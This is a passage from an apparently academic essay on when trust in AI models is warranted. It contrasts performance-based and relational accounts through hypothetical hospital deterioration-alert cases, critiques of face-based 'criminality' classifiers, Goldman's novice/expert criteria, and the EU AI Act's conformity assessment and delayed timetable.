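Testing a sample of a model's outputs can give a fair estimate of its error rate but leaves most of the errors unidentified. If 1% of AlphaFold's 200 million structures were badly wrong, experiments on a random 1,000 would find about ten of the errors and miss the other two million or so. AlphaFold does attach a confidence score to each part of a structure, which biologists can use to judge where to be careful, but the score is another output of the same model and needs testing too.

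*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that scientists can use generative models reliably if they already know enough about their subject to filter and qualify the models' output. Without that knowledge, they may be unable to build a reliable procedure around a model. Protein scientists could compare predictions with decades of experimental structures. Scientists who turn to AI because their field has little data and no good theory will have much less to compare predictions with, and will find it hard to tell a discovery from a mistake.

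Some researchers already adjust their use of AI to what they can check. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), researchers thought aloud as they worked with these tools. They gained confidence gradually by reviewing the logic of an answer, and kept the tools to lower-stakes tasks. They restricted AI when judging whether a source was relevant or correct, because its confident tone hid how uncertain such judgments are.

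AI could perhaps do the checking in fields that have no equivalent of Lean. Lee (2026) explains in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* that interest in automated tools for assessing papers is growing because peer review is under strain and journals have to deal with research fabricated by AI. Lee warns that scientists have often taken signs of credibility out of context and used them for unsuitable purposes, and thinks these tools are particularly prone to the same misuse. For example, a tool built to catch statistical errors might do that well, but a funding body might then use its scores to decide whose research to fund.

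## Cases where the two kinds of account disagree

Performance-based and relational accounts usually recommend the same models, since responsible suppliers tend to test what they sell. They disagree when a model performs well but nobody is accountable for it, or when a trusted organisation offers a model that nobody has tested. If a computer could check every line of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would not need to know who had supplied it. A hospital has no such check for its model, so it may matter who is responsible for it.

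### An accurate model from an unaccountable supplier

Suppose an anonymous programmer posts a free model online for spotting patients who are deteriorating. The hospital runs it for a year alongside its present model, without showing its scores to the doctors, and compares both models' predictions with what happened to the patients. The present model catches 80% of those who deteriorate, while the anonymous one catches 90% with no more false alarms. On the general ward, where 20 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, switching models would reduce the number missed from four to two per 1,000 patients. But nobody knows who the programmer is, and nobody replies to questions about faults.

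On a performance-based account, the anonymous model deserves more trust than the present one. The best argument for this verdict is that a contract with a named firm does nothing for the two extra patients if the firm's model fails to raise an alert. On a relational account, the hospital may rely on the anonymous model, but it has nobody to trust, because nobody has promised anything. Defenders of this view can add that a year of results describes only that year. If the hospital changes its records software, no supplier will warn it that the model no longer works. The programmer could also have built in a flaw that appears only with a rare combination of readings.

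These are good reasons for caution, but a performance-based account can accept them because they are reasons to doubt the model's future performance. The hospital can also provide the missing safeguards itself by keeping a copy that outsiders cannot alter, making a named person responsible for monitoring the model, and accepting liability for its faults. If it does all this, it should probably switch. If it won't, a patient whom the model harms has nobody to turn to, and the hospital has to weigh that against the two patients it would miss by not switching.

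### An untested model from a respected hospital

Suppose a famous teaching hospital builds its own model and starts using it without testing it. The hospital's surgeons get excellent results, and it has always been open about its mistakes. A relational account based on institutions (here, organisations) or on past experience implies that a patient there can reasonably trust the model. On a performance-based account, her trust is unwarranted, however good the hospital is.

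People's trust in a model seems to depend partly on who produced it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, describe a study by Kennedy and colleagues in which people trusted an algorithm more if it came from a prestigious university than from a private company, though this doesn't settle whether they should.

The best defence of the patient's trust is that a hospital with this record would normally test its models, and she cannot find out that it skipped the tests this time. Her trust may therefore be justified, although it is not well-grounded. The hospital's staff do not have this excuse. A reputation for surgery is also poor evidence about software, and hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had tested it, which shows that the patient's assumption can be unsafe.

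She should trust the model less when she learns that nobody tested it. If her relationship with the hospital were enough to warrant trust in the model, this news would make no difference. It matters because she had taken the hospital's reputation as a sign that somebody had tested the model. The news also gives her a reason to trust the hospital less.

The hospital could instead have told patients that it was trying out an untested model and kept all the night-time checks by nurses. The patient could then have trusted the hospital while suspending judgment about the model. A relational account explains this better, because her reason for trust would be the hospital's honesty and care, which tests of the model don't measure.

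### A secret replacement

In the third case, the hospital's supplier raises its price, so the managers replace the supplier's model over a weekend with one from another firm. Both models have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% on the same test patients, and the screens look the same. The managers don't tell the doctors or the patients.

If managers replace one model with another that has equally good evidence behind it, nobody has grounds for complaint on a simple performance-based account. On a relational account, doctors and patients could object that the managers replaced the arrangement they trusted.

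Two models with identical scores can differ more than the simple account allows. Each model catches 16 of the 20 patients who deteriorate, but not necessarily the same 16. If they miss entirely different patients, replacing one model with the other changes the result for eight of the 20. The doctor's experience with the old model could then mislead him, as it could after an update.

The models may also perform differently in conditions that the tests did not cover. Suppose 5% of nights are unlike anything in the tests, perhaps because of a heatwave or a fault in the records system. If the old supplier's products have failed on one in ten such nights and the new supplier's on four in ten, the hospital should expect such failures on 0.5% of all nights with the old model and 2% with the new one. A supplier's identity can therefore be evidence about performance, and performance-based accounts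 should count it. Computational reliabilism already does, by including social indicators of reliability.

Suppose the two models would give every patient the same score in all conditions. Replacing one with the other would then change nobody's chance of an alert. Many people would still object to the replacement, and they could appeal to consent, answerability or redress.

*Consent* is the easiest to separate from trust. If the managers had announced the change and let patients object, the complaint about secrecy would disappear, even though the new model and its supplier would be the same. Some undisclosed changes wrong nobody, such as a switch to another brand of thermometer. But if a patient agreed to let one company process her records and the hospital passed them to another, it broke the terms of her agreement. She would have this complaint even if she had never trusted the hospital,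 so it is a complaint about her rights. The secrecy still affects trust, because managers who hid a harmless change might also hide a harmful one.

*Answerability* has a better claim to be part of trust. Suppose the old supplier had promised to investigate every miss, while the new one promises nothing. Both models miss one in five of the patients who deteriorate, but only the old supplier would give families an explanation. On Hawley's theory, which defines trust by commitment, the hospital has lost a commitment it could trust the supplier to meet. On a risk-assessment theory, trust has not changed, because the risk is the same. If trust involves more than an estimate of risk, a supplier's willingness to answer for failures is a good candidate for what else it involves, though this is trust in the supplier rather than the model.

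*Redress* mostly concerns fairness. If the old supplier was insured and the new one has no assets, a patient harmed by a fault is worse off after the replacement, even though harm was no more likely. But compensation can protect people who trust nobody, and people who are fully insured need trust less. An offer to pay can show that a supplier is confident in its product, but here the two products perform equally well by stipulation, so the offer would add no evidence about them.

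A doctor can therefore use a performance-based account to judge how far to believe an alert after the replacement, but that account doesn't cover what the managers owed to the people who relied on the old arrangement.

### A judge and a face classifier

Durán and Pozzi give an example in which accuracy seems plainly insufficient for trust. They imagine a judge who sends people to prison based on Wu and Zhang's face classifier, which they say has a reported accuracy of about 95%. They regard the classifier as reliable but argue that nobody can trust its outputs. A judge who used it would violate defendants' right to due process and might imprison innocent people.

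The reported accuracy of 95% is unsound. It probably comes from the classifier's score of 0.954 for separating the two groups, which is not the share of faces it labels correctly. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) quotes an accuracy of 89.51% from the original paper, Wu and Zhang's *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*. Wu and Zhang used photographs of 1,856 people, 1,126 of them in the non-criminal group, so a program that labelled everyone non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

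The source of the photographs is a more serious problem. Wu and Zhang used an automated tool to collect the photographs of non-criminals from the internet. Of the 730 photographs in the criminal group, 330 showed wanted suspects and had been published by the Chinese authorities, and a city police department supplied the rest. Wu and Zhang stressed that these were ordinary identity photographs, not mugshots. But as Bowyer and colleagues point out, any consistent difference between the police and internet pictures would match the labels perfectly, and the classifier could use it without learning anything about criminals' faces. Wu and Zhang's check with randomly assigned labels does not rule this out, because a difference between the sources would also be a real pattern.

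Bowyer and colleagues found the same fault in a study by Hashemi and Hall, who reported 97% accuracy. All the pictures labelled criminal were digital copies of printed mugshots, made with one model of camera and saved in one file format. The others were photographs of live people, taken with various cameras and saved in a different format. One of the two later told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to retract the study.

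Even with better photographs, it would be unclear what the label "criminal" means. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five pictures of one person, taken before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, during his sentence and after his release. A developer has to decide which pictures to label "criminal", but neither planning a crime nor being convicted of it changes a face in a distinctive way. Laws also vary, so a marijuana user might be a criminal in one American state and not in another.

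As it stands, then, the example is not an objection to performance-based accounts, because they require a test to measure the right thing. It would become an objection if a sound test showed that 95% of the people the classifier labels criminal have committed a crime. The judge would still be wrong to convict on that basis, because a trial has to establish whether this defendant committed a particular act, and the classifier's output does not identify one. Out of every 1,000 people labelled criminal, 50 would be innocent, and they could not defend themselves with an alibi because the label does not specify a time or place.

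A defender of a performance-based account can say that the judge is entitled to be 95% confident that the defendant has committed some crime, but is not entitled to punish him for it. This is consistent, but the defender then concedes that a well-supported prediction can be an unacceptable reason for a decision. Wu and Zhang never proposed using predictions this way. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, they said they had intended their work only for academic discussion.

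### Whether the two kinds of trust go round in a circle

The patient on the ward will probably never see a test result, and if she hears of one she will have to take somebody's word for it. This leads to a regress argument against performance-based accounts:

1. Trust in a model is warranted only by evidence of how well it performs.
2. Almost everyone gets this evidence from somebody else.
3. So almost everyone needs a reason to trust whoever reports the evidence, which usually means trusting an organisation such as a regulator or auditor.

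A similar argument applies to trust in those organisations:

1. A regulator's approval is a good reason to trust a model only if the regulator tends to approve good models.
2. Whether it does so depends on how those models perform.
3. So anyone who relies on the regulator needs evidence about performance.

Taken together, the arguments may be circular. The patient trusts the model to work because the regulator approved it, trusts the regulator because the models it approves work, and believes those models work because the regulator says so. This reasoning would justify trust in a regulator that approved every model just as well as trust in a careful one.

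Demanding an explanation of the model does not avoid the problem. Durán and Pozzi point out that a tool for explaining a model may be wrong, or favour the interests of whoever made it. If people check it with another tool, they have to check that one too. Eventually they must either reach something they can examine for themselves or accept a tool on faith.

Non-experts can break the circle if they can see some of the results for themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

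Suppose the developer's statistician says the model works on the general ward and a university researcher says it doesn't. The patient cannot follow the statistics, but she may notice that only one of them answers every objection. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise, but warns that a practised debater can look better informed than he is. The patient can also ask who pays each of them. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

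Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. A novice can't check in advance a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it was right. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether a repair worked. Once novices have verified some experts this way, they have reason to trust others whom those experts train or recommend.

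Counting the experts who agree is less reliable, because some may simply be repeating what others have said. Goldman shows this with probabilities, and the same reasoning applies to auditors. When auditors X and Y both approve a model, the strength of the evidence that it is sound is:

[P(X approves | sound) / P(X approves | faulty)] × [P(Y approves | X approves, sound) / P(Y approves | X approves, faulty)]

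If X approves 95% of sound models and 20% of faulty ones, a sound model is 4.75 times as likely as a faulty one to be approved. If Y signs whatever X has signed, Y's approval adds nothing. The same is true if Y signs only 80% of the models X has approved, but equally often for sound and faulty ones. If Y repeats the tests with the same error rates as X, and their errors are independent, a sound model is about 22.6 times as likely as a faulty one to get both approvals. With faults in 10% of submitted models, the share of approved models that are faulty then falls from about 2% to about 0.5%. Y can use X's work and still add something, as long as Y examines X's reasons critically and is more likely to reject a faulty model than a sound one.

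Levy (2024) objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices can use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust they already have. Opponents of climate science, for instance, can cite their own supposed experts and dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink. Showing that they are wrong requires knowing how much scientists in that field should depend on one another, which takes expertise. People who start out trusting the wrong sources may therefore use the same criteria and come to trust more of them.

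This objection is strong against relying on agreement and credentials but weaker against relying on track records, since people who trust different astronomers will see the same eclipse. However, a hospital ward provides few results as plain as an eclipse, and neither the patient nor the public can see which patients the model missed.

Somebody therefore has to make the results public. Suppose a regulator publishes a list of the 60 models it has approved, and independent researchers follow up all of them and find no serious fault. By the 3/n rule, this supports a rate of faulty approvals below 5%. A journalist or a patients' group could report this finding without understanding any of the models. If the regulator did the follow-up itself, the same result would be much weaker evidence.

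Under these conditions, experts verify the models, and the public judges the experts by how earlier models turned out. Trust in the regulator is not viciously circular, because it depends on results that came in before the regulator considered the present model. It becomes viciously circular when the organisation being judged controls the evidence about its own performance, as the Post Office largely did with Horizon.

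### Trustworthiness in the European Union's AI Act

Lawmakers also have to decide whether trustworthiness belongs to a model or to the arrangements around it. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, aims to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" (Article 1, quoted in *Beyond Trustworthy AI*). It sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses outright, and requires high-risk systems to pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. Systems that pass carry the CE mark, which manufacturers already put on toys and electrical goods. The Act treats trustworthiness largely as a property that somebody can certify in advance.

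Regulators have a reasonable case for doing this. Laux and colleagues report that in 2020 the European Commission, which proposed the Act, saw lack of trust as a main obstacle to wider use of AI and wanted to create an "ecosystem of trust". A hospital cannot investigate every product it buys, and a mark based on common requirements saves it from starting afresh each time. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the CE mark as a heuristic within an epistemic division of labour, in which buyers rely on the mark and regulators oversee the process behind it. If the oversight works, this arrangement resembles the one Goldman's argument supports.

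Laux and colleagues criticise the Commission's 2021 proposal for treating "trustworthy" as if it meant "of acceptable risk". Under the proposal, the judgement of which risks are acceptable would fall mostly to developers, who want to sell their systems, and the people affected might judge differently. They also argue that trustworthiness has to be maintained after a system goes on sale, through repeated checks, communication and accountability, and that it depends on the organisations that use the system as well as on the technology.

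Their objection to the outside assessors, known as notified bodies, is more practical. The proposal required these bodies to be independent, but developers would choose and pay them, which creates the conflict of interest that Shapiro found among accounting firms. Developers might also win trust with safeguards that do little. Studies have found that people trust a system more when they hear that a human is involved in its decisions, and Laux and colleagues warn that this could increase trust even if the human barely influences the result.

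Defenders of the Act can answer that it also provides for monitoring after a system goes on sale. A stronger answer would be to present the CE mark as a minimum standard, not as proof that a system deserves trust. Both models in the secret replacement could carry the mark, so the doctor could not learn of the change from it. Caltagirone and colleagues argue that trustworthiness belongs to a network of people and technology, not to the technology alone, and want regulation to define it for everyone involved in building AI and supplying its information. Their view is close to the *Ubuntu*-based criticism of mere compliance.

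The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the timetable updated in October 2026, amendments adopted earlier that year changed the start dates to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. Regulators will presume that a high-risk system complies with the Act's requirements if it conforms to the relevant *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard had appeared. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so it concerns how a developer works rather than how accurate its model is. The Commission had not yet requested any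 standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not bring the same presumption of compliance.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism from Laux and colleagues, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Patients can die if stricter checks keep a good model off the wards. The anonymous programmer's model would catch two more patients in every 1,000, but it has no supplier to take it through an assessment, so the hospital would have to do that itself or go without the model.
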